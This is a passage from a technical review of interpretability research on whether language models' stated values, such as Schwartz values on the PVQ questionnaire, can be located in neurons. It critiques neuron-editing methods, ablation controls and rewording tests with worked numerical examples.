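NeVA then calculates the cosine similarity between W and each neuron's output direction. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. In most experiments the researchers edited the 3% of neurons with the largest cosines, ignoring the sign. In Llama 3 8B, this is about 430 neurons in each layer they edit. They change each neuron's activation, a, according to the sign of its activation and the sign of its cosine, s:

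new activation = a × (1 + sign(a) × sign(s) × β)

The strength β was usually 0.9. The table shows the four possible cases.

| Output direction | Original activation | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the value | 2 | 3.8 |
| Towards the value | −2 | −0.2 |
| Away from the value | 2 | 0.2 |
| Away from the value | −2 | −3.8 |

A negative activation reverses a neuron's output. In the last row, the neuron's output direction points away from the value, but the negative activation makes the neuron push towards it, so NeVA strengthens that push. In the second and third rows, NeVA weakens pushes away from the value.

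Unlike ValueLocate, NeVA does not compare how active a neuron is in texts about different values. It uses only the output direction. This makes the method cheap, but it also affects what a successful edit means. If w is the neuron's output direction, the edit changes what the neuron adds to the residual stream by

β × |a| × sign(s) × w

In all four cases, this change points at least partly towards the value. Editing hundreds of such neurons therefore adds an approximate value direction, whose size depends on how active the neurons are in the current context. This could work even with neurons that normally have nothing to do with values, as long as their outputs point the right way.

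This also makes the random control easy to pass. Yang and colleagues found that editing the same number of random neurons left the model's behaviour close to the original. Most random neurons have output directions nearly at a right angle to W, so editing them hardly moves the residual stream towards the value. The control therefore can't show that the selected neurons normally carry the value. A more informative control would use neurons whose outputs align equally well with W but which respond no differently to texts that express the value than to other texts.

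The features that best distinguish two kinds of text are evidently not always those that most affect a model's answers. Han and colleagues also trained probes, which classified texts very accurately (an F1 of about 0.95). But adding the unprompted probe directions to Qwen 2.5 7B raised PVQ scores by only 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the differences in means. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 0.88 and 1.45, respectively.

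### How large the leakage is

Yang and colleagues used 100 open-ended questions for each value instead of questionnaire items. Each question required the model to choose between actions, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the response followed the target value. For achievement in Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 6% in the unedited model, 28% with ConVA and 52% with NeVA. Editing 5% of the neurons instead of 3% raised the rate to 64%, but the share of fluent responses fell from 98% to 93%. NeVA had little effect on general knowledge. Averaged over edits for all ten values, the MMLU score fell from 65.7% to 64.1% in Llama 3 8B and rose from 72.6% to 72.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

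The leakage ratio compares an unintended rise in a value with the rise that steering towards that value would produce:

leakage ratio = (rise in value B when steering towards A) / (rise in value B when steering towards B)

For example, if steering towards achievement raises the success rate for power from 10% to 25%, and steering towards power raises it from 10% to 40%, the ratio is 15 / 30 = 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, the ratio averaged over all pairs of values was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA.

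This is an improvement, but 0.402 is still high. On average, an edit aimed at one value raised each other value by about 40% as much as an edit aimed at that other value. If NeVA's neurons were specific to individual values, the ratio should be much closer to zero.

The comparison with ConVA also partly reflects how much each method raises the value it targets. NeVA increased the success rate for achievement by 46 points and ConVA by 22. If an edit towards another value raised achievement by ten points under both methods, the ratio would be 0.22 for NeVA and 0.45 for ConVA, even though the unintended change was the same. The measure also counts every fall as zero, so chance fluctuations can only raise the average.

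The ratio counts a rise in a neighbouring value as an error and leaves out a fall in an opposing one, although Schwartz's circle predicts both. Yang and colleagues partly address this by checking where the leakage goes. With NeVA, most of it stayed within the same higher-order group, while with ConVA it spread more widely. They regard some leakage between related values as a consequence of the theory rather than a fault that a better method could remove. A fuller test would also check whether opposing values fall by the expected amount.

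### What amplification leaves open about default answers

These experiments show that researchers can change a model's stated values by amplifying neurons or adding value directions, but they do not explain the answers the model gives without intervention. A prompt that tells a model to value power also raises its power score, but that prompt plays no part in the model's default answers. Similarly, an amplified neuron or an added direction could change a score without contributing much to the default answers.

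The size of the intervention makes this problem worse. Han and colleagues added their directions to Qwen 2.5 7B with a factor of 4, so the shift was four times the average difference between responses that express a value and responses that do not. They also multiplied neuron activations by 7 in that model.

Han and colleagues also found that adding a value's direction raised its score more when the unsteered model had rated that value low. The correlation between the original score and the gain was −0.66 for unprompted directions and −0.74 for prompted ones. This is partly because a score near 6 has little room to rise. But the result means that researchers can find an effective direction for power in a model that rates power low by default, so the existence of that direction cannot explain why the model ranks power below benevolence.

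To explain how the unedited model ranks values, researchers would need to measure the neurons or directions while that model answers the questionnaire. They would also need to distinguish activity that reflects a portrait's topic from activity that reflects the model's endorsement of it. A portrait of somebody who wants to be rich could activate a power direction whether the model answers 1 or 6, because the portrait is about wealth. The activity would therefore have to predict the rating among portraits of the same value, or among repeated answers to the same portrait. Changing the activity slightly, within its normal range, should then move the rating by the amount that this relationship predicts.

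Removing the neurons' activity or the value direction from the unedited model would test whether its default answer depends on them. ValueLocate comes closest to this test when it weakens a value by suppressing the neurons that support it, but it also amplifies the neurons that oppose it, so either change could cause the low scores that follow. A successful edit also does not show where a value is stored, since researchers have changed a model's factual knowledge by editing layers other than those where the fact seemed to be located.

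## Tests of whether ablation shows where something is stored

The claim that a model stores a value in particular neurons comes from research on factual knowledge. Researchers located a fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, in a handful of neurons, switched those neurons off and found that the correct answer became less likely. Studies of value neurons use the same method. Other researchers have since tested how much this method reveals about storage, mostly with facts, grammar and reasoning tasks rather than questionnaires.

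### Feed-forward layers as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each neuron in a feed-forward layer works like an entry in a memory. The neuron's "key" is the input pattern that determines when it responds, and its "value" is its output direction, which is unrelated to the values that models state in questionnaires.

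"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, using the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of a neuron's 25 passages and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron responded to passages about television shows, and another to military passages ending in "base" or "bases".

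The same study contains evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in one neuron. Each neuron had 3.6 patterns on average, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron.

### Knowledge neurons and integrated gradients

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went further and looked for the neurons that express individual facts. They used BERT, a small model that fills in blanks, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each prompt they gave every neuron an attribution score:

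attribution = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

Here ā is the neuron's normal activation, P(a) is the probability of the correct answer when the researchers set the activation to a, and P′ is the slope of P. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to ā in 20 steps, calculated the slope at each step, averaged the slopes and multiplied the result by ā.

Averaging matters because the slope at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the probability rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.8. If the neuron's normal activation is 2, the slope there is zero, so an attribution based only on that slope would be zero. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.3, which gives an attribution of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

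The method is an application of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed to divide a network's output among its inputs. They proved that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a chosen baseline. When only one neuron changes and the baseline is zero, this means that

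attribution = P(ā) − P(0)

In the example, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A neuron's score is therefore the amount by which the probability falls when the researcher sets that neuron to zero, apart from a small approximation error.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues used several differently worded prompts and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the required share of prompts until the average number of neurons was between two and five. The average of 4.13 neurons per fact results largely from that target, so it does not show that BERT needs only four neurons to store a fact.

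Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered the probability by just 1.5%. Studies that select value neurons by how active they are may therefore pick neurons that have little effect on the model's answers.

The 29% fall is weaker evidence of storage than it appears. The method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability, which nearly guarantees a fall on the same prompts. The study's other results are more informative. The selected neurons were more active on web texts that mentioned both parts of a fact (0.49 on average) than on texts that mentioned only its subject (0.02). When the researchers erased 20 neurons linked to birthplaces, perplexity rose by 107% on prompts about birthplaces and by 1% on prompts about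 other relations. The researchers used random neurons as a control only when they tested rewriting facts. Editing the selected neurons produced the new answer 34% of the time, while editing random neurons never did.

### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best way to change a fact in a language model is to change the layer that stores it. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and examined layers rather than individual neurons.

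Causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, has three steps. First, the model completes a prompt. For example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", it assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher then adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001. Finally, the researcher runs the noisy prompt again but copies in the original output of a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises to 0.46, those layers have restored about half of the lost probability.

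ROME is a method that changes a fact in a model by rewriting weights in one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Across 652 facts edited this way, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

Part of the reason is that ROME nearly always works. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But if an edit succeeds at almost every layer, its success at one layer isn't evidence that the fact was stored there. Tracing also predicted success poorly for three other editing methods and for related tasks such as erasing a fact. Once Hase and colleagues accounted for the choice of layer, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

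They still see a use for causal tracing. They think it shows where information about a fact passes through the unedited model, while editing shows where a researcher can intervene to change the answer. Amplifying value neurons, like editing, is a test of where a researcher can intervene.

### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether the method finds knowledge at all. They applied it to grammatical agreement in BERT, using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The method identified the same neuron in every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". It identified a different neuron in 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% of pairings with "that". By the measures used for facts, the method located grammatical number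 about as precisely as it locates facts such as the name of a capital city.

Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which the researchers had not used to find it. Although this result fits a general rule, the neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together, because switching it off had the same effect on "scattered". That word more often precedes a plural noun, but it can also precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting".

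The interventions also rarely changed the model's choice. On one set of sentences, BERT preferred the correct word in 100% of cases before the intervention and in 94.8% after it, the largest fall among the four sets reported. A large change in probability can leave the answer the same, because a correct word that starts at 0.60 and falls by 29% is still at 0.43, which may be higher than any alternative. On a questionnaire, the expected score could likewise change a lot while the model keeps writing the same digit.

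Niu and colleagues argue that if a model knows something, rewording should not change its answer. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. However, the edit's failure to generalise may be due more to the edit itself than to how the unedited model represents dentists. Whether an effect generalises still matters for values, because a neuron that affects ratings of one set of questionnaire portraits might have no effect on the model's advice.

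*Darkness Visible* (2026), a later study of the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, concludes that knowledge neurons help to route the computation, while the knowledge itself is spread over about 3,040 other neurons in the layer.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

A model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each, an arrangement called superposition. Each neuron then helps represent several concepts, so removing the neurons that represent benevolence may also affect other concepts.

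*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with learned features in two Gemma 2 models. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a much larger set. The researchers gave the models 2,591 facts at a time and varied how many came from five chosen relations. Features linked to those relations became more active as the share of relevant facts rose. The corresponding neurons were active even when no facts were relevant, and their average activity changed little. Removing the features lowered the probability of the correct answer about 1.9 times as much as removing the neurons.

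The most effective features came from the residual stream, which also contains the output of earlier layers, so removing one can remove more than a feed-forward neuron contributes. Removing features from within the feed-forward layer had a somewhat smaller effect, but still a larger one than removing neurons. To remove a feature, the researchers also had to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which could itself impair the model.

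Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much less difference between neurons and learned features. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they located the relevant neurons, switched them off, and compared the fall in accuracy with the average fall from switching off the neurons for the other five tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the extra fall from switching off the task's own neurons was 29.7% of the original accuracy. For learned features, it was 28.3%. In this test, the features were no more specific to a task than the neurons, though they may be easier to interpret.

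Researchers can check whether value neurons also serve other concepts by recording what activates them in ordinary text, as *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* does, and by measuring what else changes when the neurons are turned off.

### The choice of replacement activation

Setting an activation to zero can disrupt later layers, so zero is not a neutral replacement. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), replacing the activation with an average, or with one from another input, removes only the information that varies between the inputs used and preserves what they share.

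Those inputs therefore determine what the experiment tests. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 0.2 on ordinary text, 5 on benevolence portraits and 4 on all other portraits. One portrait in ten is about benevolence.

| Replacement for a benevolence portrait | New activation | Information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | That the text is a portrait, and that it is about benevolence |
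| Average over ordinary text | 0.2 | Nearly the same |
| Average over all portraits | 4.1 | Mainly that it is about benevolence |
| Activation from a power portrait | 4 | That it is about benevolence |

Most of this neuron's activity reflects the format of the questionnaire. If the rating drops with the first two replacements but not with the others, the neuron probably helps the model process portraits in general.

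*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model reduced to the parts needed for one task had to keep more parts when the rest were set to zero than when they were replaced with averages. Some of the damage from zeroing evidently came from the zeros themselves. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) adds another option, replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, which can differ from its average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) starts from the average and searches for the constant that does the least harm, so any remaining damage is hard to attribute to a poor choice of constant.

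Setting activations to zero does not always give misleading results. Li and Subramani used zeros in their main experiments and reported the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with average activations. Testing value neurons with several replacement activations would show whether a result for those neurons is equally robust.

### Compensation by other parts of the model

Ablation can also miss neurons that matter. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce a benevolence rating of 5, and the rating falls to 3 only when both are switched off. Switching off one at a time changes nothing, so an attribution score based on ablating single neurons would be zero for both, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that neither is involved.

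Hase and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this kind of redundancy. A ROME edit to one layer could apparently override information that had built up over five or ten other layers. If so, the other layers may also be able to make up for the loss of that one, though the experiment did not test this.

In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, the model had to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Switching off the neurons selected for this task did not change the model's accuracy. This null result is ambiguous because other neurons may have compensated, or the method may have selected the wrong ones.

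Researchers can test for compensation by switching neurons off together as well as separately. They can also fix the outputs of later layers at their original values, so that those layers cannot respond to the ablation. If an ablation affects the answer only when the later layers are fixed, those layers were compensating for it.

### General damage

A fall in a score may mean the model has lost something it needs for every task. Li and Subramani found a clear case of this when they switched off whole attention heads and feed-forward layers instead of neurons. For most tasks, switching off the components selected for the task did more damage than switching off the same number of random components of the same types. But with one of their two selection methods, switching off the components selected for a different task did almost as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.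 Random components were therefore too weak a control, as they were for the attention heads in the study of moral judgments described earlier.

For individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Neurons can therefore be specific to a task, at least when the tasks are as different as addition and science questions.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 46 tasks in six models. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on one task and replaced their activations with those from the other problem in each pair. They then measured accuracy on other tasks.

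| Source of the neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Replacing an activation with one from the alternative problem could push the model towards that problem's answer, which is different from removing information. However, replacing activations with zeros or averages gave similar results.

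This is the best evidence here that ablation can separate broad abilities, but values are harder to tell apart than these domains. Ablating social reasoning, the domain nearest to values, had the smallest effect on the domain's own tasks. In Li and Subramani's study, the only two tasks whose neurons overlapped noticeably were the easy and hard versions of the same science test.

To check whether switching off the neurons selected for one value damages the model more generally, researchers need to switch off neurons that the same method selected for other values, and to test abilities unrelated to values.

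### Whether the selected set is unique

The phrase "the benevolence neurons" implies that there is only one such set. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested a similar claim about truthfulness and attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier method selected 16 of the model's 1,024 heads and shifted their outputs in a direction that separates true answers from false ones. Shifting the selected heads this way worked clearly better than shifting random heads.

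Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as training the full model to be truthful, but editing 16 random heads often did too. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each as effective, although none of the five had activations especially good at distinguishing true from false answers.

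The original random control failed because the edit suited the selected heads better than the random ones. The random controls for ValueLocate and NeVA may have the same weakness. The result casts less doubt on ablation, which removes a component and so cannot train a new behaviour into it.

Ablation studies can find different sets of neurons for the same task. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods, and the sets they found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.16, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 neurons with that overlap would share only about 28. Both methods still found neurons that were specific to their tasks, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

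The neurons also varied between examples of one task. For each example, the researchers took the 10% of neurons that the method ranked highest for importance, then kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. The kept neurons were important for accuracy, but they made up only about 4% of a typical example's set, or roughly 900 of the 23,000 neurons selected in a model with 229,376.

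A study of values should therefore select neurons with at least two methods and on different halves of the items, and report how much the sets overlap. If the study amplifies neurons, it should also look for the best edit to randomly chosen neurons.

### From small models to larger ones

Nearly all the studies of value neurons used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and found that language and three kinds of reasoning were separate from each other in all six. In GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from reasoning, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. A small model may therefore lack a specialisation that appears in more capable ones, so failing to find value neurons in a small model does not rule them out in a larger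 one.

Positive results may also fail to carry over to other models, even ones of similar size. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a search for neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing. The clearest examples, and the clearest effects of intervening on them, were in Qwen 2.5 7B. Results in the other models tested were weaker and less consistent. Researchers can show how far a result generalises only by repeating the same procedure across several model families and sizes and reporting the models where it fails. Outsiders cannot do this for models whose weights are not released.

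### A convincing ablation of a stated value

For benevolence on the PVQ, a convincing study would combine the following tests.

| Test | Expected result if the neurons have a specific role |
|---|---|
| Held-out items | Raw ratings change on benevolence portraits that played no part in selecting the neurons |
| Matched random neurons | Ratings barely change over many random draws from the same layers, with similar activity and equally large changes in activation |
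| Other values | Raw ratings for distant values stay about the same, and neurons selected for those values have little effect on benevolence |
| General ability | The model still understands the portraits, uses the scale correctly and answers factual questions |
| Several replacement activations | Ratings move in the same direction with zeros, averages and activations from other portraits |
| Reverse intervention | Restoring the neurons' activity moves the rating back |

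The PVQ has too few benevolence items to split between selecting neurons and testing them. Li and Subramani had 1,000 examples of each task for selection and 200 for testing. Researchers studying values would have to either write many more portraits and have people check what those portraits measure, or select neurons with one questionnaire and test them with another.

The comparison with other values should include some that the model normally rates low. If an ablation merely disrupted the model and pushed every rating to 4, benevolence would fall from 6, but power would rise from 1.

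For the reverse intervention, the researcher could remove benevolence from a portrait, for example by replacing "help the people around her" with "impress the people around her". The model would then rate the changed portrait with the selected neurons held at their activations from the original. If the rating moved towards the original one, this would show that the neurons can influence the rating at activations that occur naturally, which strong amplification does not test.

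Liga and colleagues' study of moral judgments comes closest to this design, although it used only one kind of replacement activation and no questionnaire items.

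## Following a reworded question inside the model

Suppose a model rates the portrait "It is important to her to help the people around her" as 6, and a researcher finds 200 neurons whose ablation lowers that rating. If these neurons store benevolence, ablating them should also lower the rating of a reworded portrait, such as "Helping those around her matters to her". If the reworded portrait's rating stays at 6, the neurons' effect depends more on the wording of the sentence than on the value it describes.

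Rewording a value questionnaire and ablating neurons on the same items would test both the stability of value profiles and their location in neurons, by comparing the answers to two wordings and the neurons behind them. No study appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from studies of political statements, facts and rating tasks.

### Restoring the original answer

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, traced the effect of rewording inside four models: Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion. The models rated their agreement with 239 policy statements on a seven-point scale. The statements came from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. Each rewording changed one feature of the sentence, as in these invented versions of "Schools should ban phones".

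| Edit | Invented example | Meaning | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Schools should not ban phones | Reversed | 239 |
| Opposite | Schools should allow phones | Reversed | 239 |
| Passive | Phones should be banned by schools | Kept | 194 |
| It-cleft | It is phones that schools should ban | Kept | 236 |
| Wh-cleft | What schools should ban is phones | Kept | 238 |
| Support verb | Schools should impose a ban on phones | Kept | 122 |

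The models answered each version of a question 30 times. Huang and colleagues counted a flip only if both versions had a clear leaning and the two leanings did not fit the edit. Flip rates varied by edit, reaching 27% in the smaller Gemma and 14% in the larger Qwen. In the smaller Gemma, edits that kept the meaning typically moved the answer by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points between repeated answers to the same wording. The larger models flipped less, but they also gave fewer clear answers, and a move from agreement to neutrality does not count as a flip.

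To find where the shift occurs inside the model, the researchers used activation patching, which resembles the last step of causal tracing. They ran the original statement and saved the model's activations. They then ran the reworded statement and replaced one output in one layer with the saved version, at the last token before the answer. This output came from the attention part, the feed-forward part or the whole layer. They scored the result as follows:

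restoration = 1 − (distance from the original answers after patching / distance before patching)

The distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. For example, if a model always answers 6 to the original statement and 3 to the reworded one, the distance is 3. If patching changes the second answer to 5, the distance falls to 1 and the restoration score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

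In all four models, whole-layer outputs from the middle and late layers restored the original answers best. Attention and feed-forward outputs had much weaker effects. The pattern was similar across edits, so Huang and colleagues suggest that the later steps are largely the same whichever edit caused the shift.

Part of this result follows from the design of a transformer. The model calculates its answer from the residual stream at the last token, so replacing that stream after the final layer must restore the original answer completely. The experiment also shows how deep in the model restoration becomes possible. Huang and colleagues point out that the shift may originate somewhere other than the places where a researcher can restore the answer.

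Patching a layer's feed-forward output replaces the contributions of all the neurons in that layer at once, yet it had a weak effect. A few neurons in a single layer are therefore unlikely to produce the whole shift at the last token. The shift could still depend on neurons spread over several layers, or on neurons that act on earlier tokens.

The choice of statements also limits what the patching shows about instability. In the two larger models, edits that kept the meaning changed too few answers to analyse, so the researchers patched only negations and opposites. For those edits, they used pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its answer. The results for the larger models therefore show how a change of meaning leads the model to change its answer. Only the two 4-billion-parameter models provide evidence about rewordings that keep the meaning.

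### Different neurons for different phrasings of a fact

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons across phrasings. They tested three models on 27,610 facts, with several fill-in-the-blank phrasings for each type of fact. For each phrasing, they located neurons with Dai and colleagues' attribution method and two alternatives. Dai and colleagues had kept only the neurons that scored highly on most phrasings of a fact, which hides differences between phrasings.

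Chen and colleagues measured the agreement between phrasings with a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found with at least two phrasings / neurons found with at least one

Suppose the method locates neurons {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F} for three phrasings of the same fact. Two of the six neurons appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/6 = 0.33. If a neuron had to appear in all three sets to count, the score would be 1/6 = 0.17. The researchers chose the more lenient score to reduce the effect of localisation errors, and classified a fact as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1.

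| Model | Inconsistent facts, Dai's method | Inconsistent facts, all three methods agree | Average score of inconsistent facts, Dai's method | Average score of other facts, Dai's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 55% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 77% | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Even the facts that passed the threshold had low scores. In Llama 3 8B, on average only about one in six of their neurons appeared under more than one phrasing. Some of this disagreement could come from the cut-off used to select neurons. If a neuron ranks just above the cut-off for one phrasing and just below it for another, the score counts this as a full mismatch, although the neuron's estimated effect has hardly changed.

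The researchers therefore also erased neurons by setting their weights to zero. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The first score measures how well the erasure worked on the phrasing used to find the neurons, and the second measures how well it worked on other phrasings of the same fact. The third measures how well the model preserved its answers to unrelated questions. All three have a maximum of 1.

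| Facts | Neurons erased | Same phrasing | Other phrasings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one phrasing | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | From one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | From all phrasings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | From all phrasings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Chosen for consistency | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

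For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one phrasing had little effect on the other phrasings. Erasing all the neurons found with at least one phrasing did affect them, but it also damaged the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that a fact's location depends on the query, which they call "query localization". They propose that different phrasings correspond to different neurons and that the attention part of the model selects which ones become active. When they suppressed strong attention connections, activity fell in the neurons for the current phrasing but changed little in the neurons for other phrasings.

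The last row of the table complicates this conclusion. For this row, the researchers chose neurons whose scores were high on average and varied little between phrasings. Erasing these neurons affected the other phrasings almost as much as it did for consistent facts, and did little damage to the model. Many inconsistent facts may therefore have neurons that affect several phrasings but that a search with one phrasing misses. However, the researchers appear to have selected the neurons using the same phrasings they tested, so the effect might be smaller on a new phrasing. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives preliminary evidence of a similar pattern in another task, where paraphrases of a prompt shared a core of connections between model components. Searching with the original wording alone missed 23 connections.

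### What carries over from facts to values

The method of Chen and colleagues applies directly to questionnaires. A researcher can locate neurons separately for each wording, measure the overlap, and ablate one set while the model answers the other wording. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for questionnaires, because value items differ from facts in ways that could raise or lower the overlap.

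A questionnaire could produce more overlap than a short fill-in-the-blank sentence because of its format alone. Rewording a portrait leaves the instructions and the scale unchanged, whereas rewording a fill-in-the-blank sentence changes much of the prompt. For example, neurons that make the digit 5 more likely could appear under both wordings of a benevolence portrait and also for a portrait about power.

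A value is broader than a fact. Every phrasing of a question about Ireland's capital has the same answer, "Dublin", but the portraits for benevolence describe different kinds of conduct. Neurons for benevolence would have to be shared across those portraits, as well as across the wordings of each one. Questions about values also have no correct answer, so a changed rating is not necessarily an error.

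Experiments with rating scales better indicate how much overlap to expect. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate texts from 1 to 5, for instance on grammar. They located the most important connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, rather than single neurons, then reworded the instruction and located the connections again.

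In Qwen 2.5 7B, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 74.9% of the connections found for either the original or the reworded instructions were found for both. The overlap between two halves of the examples with the same wording was 65 to 70%, so rewording the instructions made no more difference than using other examples. When the researchers also renamed labels in the prompt, such as changing "Premise" to "Statement A", the overlap fell to 52.4%. Random sets of connections overlapped by less than 5%, but sets for different judging tasks overlapped by 24 to 49%, so an overlap far above chance can reflect what judging tasks have in common.

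These figures are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues. One reason may be that a feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, so two prompts can use the same block but different neurons within it. Another may be that Feldhus and colleagues reworded only the instruction, not the texts to be rated, and averaged over many examples, while Chen and colleagues rephrased the statement of each fact.

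### Studies close to a joint test

The closest work on a value questionnaire is Han and colleagues' amplification experiment. Translating an item changes every word, so an effect on PVQ answers in several languages is some evidence that the effect transfers across wordings. However, the experiment did not ablate the neurons.

In their study of moral judgments, Liga and colleagues also examined 14 sets of learned features. In 12 of the sets, when the sentence included "morally", more features separated moral phrases from phrases about other norms than separated those other norms from each other. Without the word, this was true in only three sets. The features that their initial search had labelled moral mostly detected the final word of the prompt rather than what the phrase was about. A search that always uses the PVQ's usual opening could likewise select neurons that respond to the wording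 of that opening.

*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) tested features for personality traits instead of values. A language model paraphrased 500 pairs of sentences for each trait, and the researchers repeated their search on the paraphrases. The features they selected still exceeded the original thresholds. This shows that the search also works on paraphrases, but it doesn't show that the search found the same features, because two different sets could both exceed the thresholds.

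Keeping only a fixed number of the most active neurons can also distort comparisons between prompts. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded the most active neurons on 54 moral prompts and used automated descriptions to identify those related to ethics. These made up about 5% of the recorded neurons in every group of prompts, but the highest-ranked one had a median rank of 3 in dilemmas about a runaway trolley and 9 in the other groups. A study that kept only the top five neurons would usually include an ethics neuron for the trolley dilemmas and miss it for the other prompts. The researchers did not intervene on the neurons, so the ranks do not show how much any of them affected the answers.

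### A joint test with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has two wordings, A and B, of a set of benevolence portraits, and people have confirmed that they mean the same. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. The researcher selects 200 neurons with each wording, and 60 neurons appear in both sets. If the two sets were random, the expected number of shared neurons would be

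200 × 200 / 458,752 ≈ 0.09

The overlap ratio, calculated as in Li and Subramani's study, is

60 / (200 + 200 − 60) = 60 / 340 ≈ 0.18

The researcher then ablates the neurons found with wording A and, separately, 200 random neurons. The table shows how far the raw benevolence score falls.

| Neurons ablated | Fall on wording A | Fall on wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Found with wording A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
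| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Only a seventh of the net effect transfers to wording B, even though the two sets share almost 700 times as many neurons as expected by chance. These results are compatible because the overlap doesn't measure how much each neuron contributes to the effect. The 60 shared neurons might help the model use the answer scale, while the other 140 might produce most of the effect on wording A. Ablating the two groups separately would test this explanation.

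The transfer could also be zero. If the fall varied between random sets with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fall of 0.2 on wording B would be only one standard deviation above the random average, compared with seven for the fall of 0.8 on wording A.

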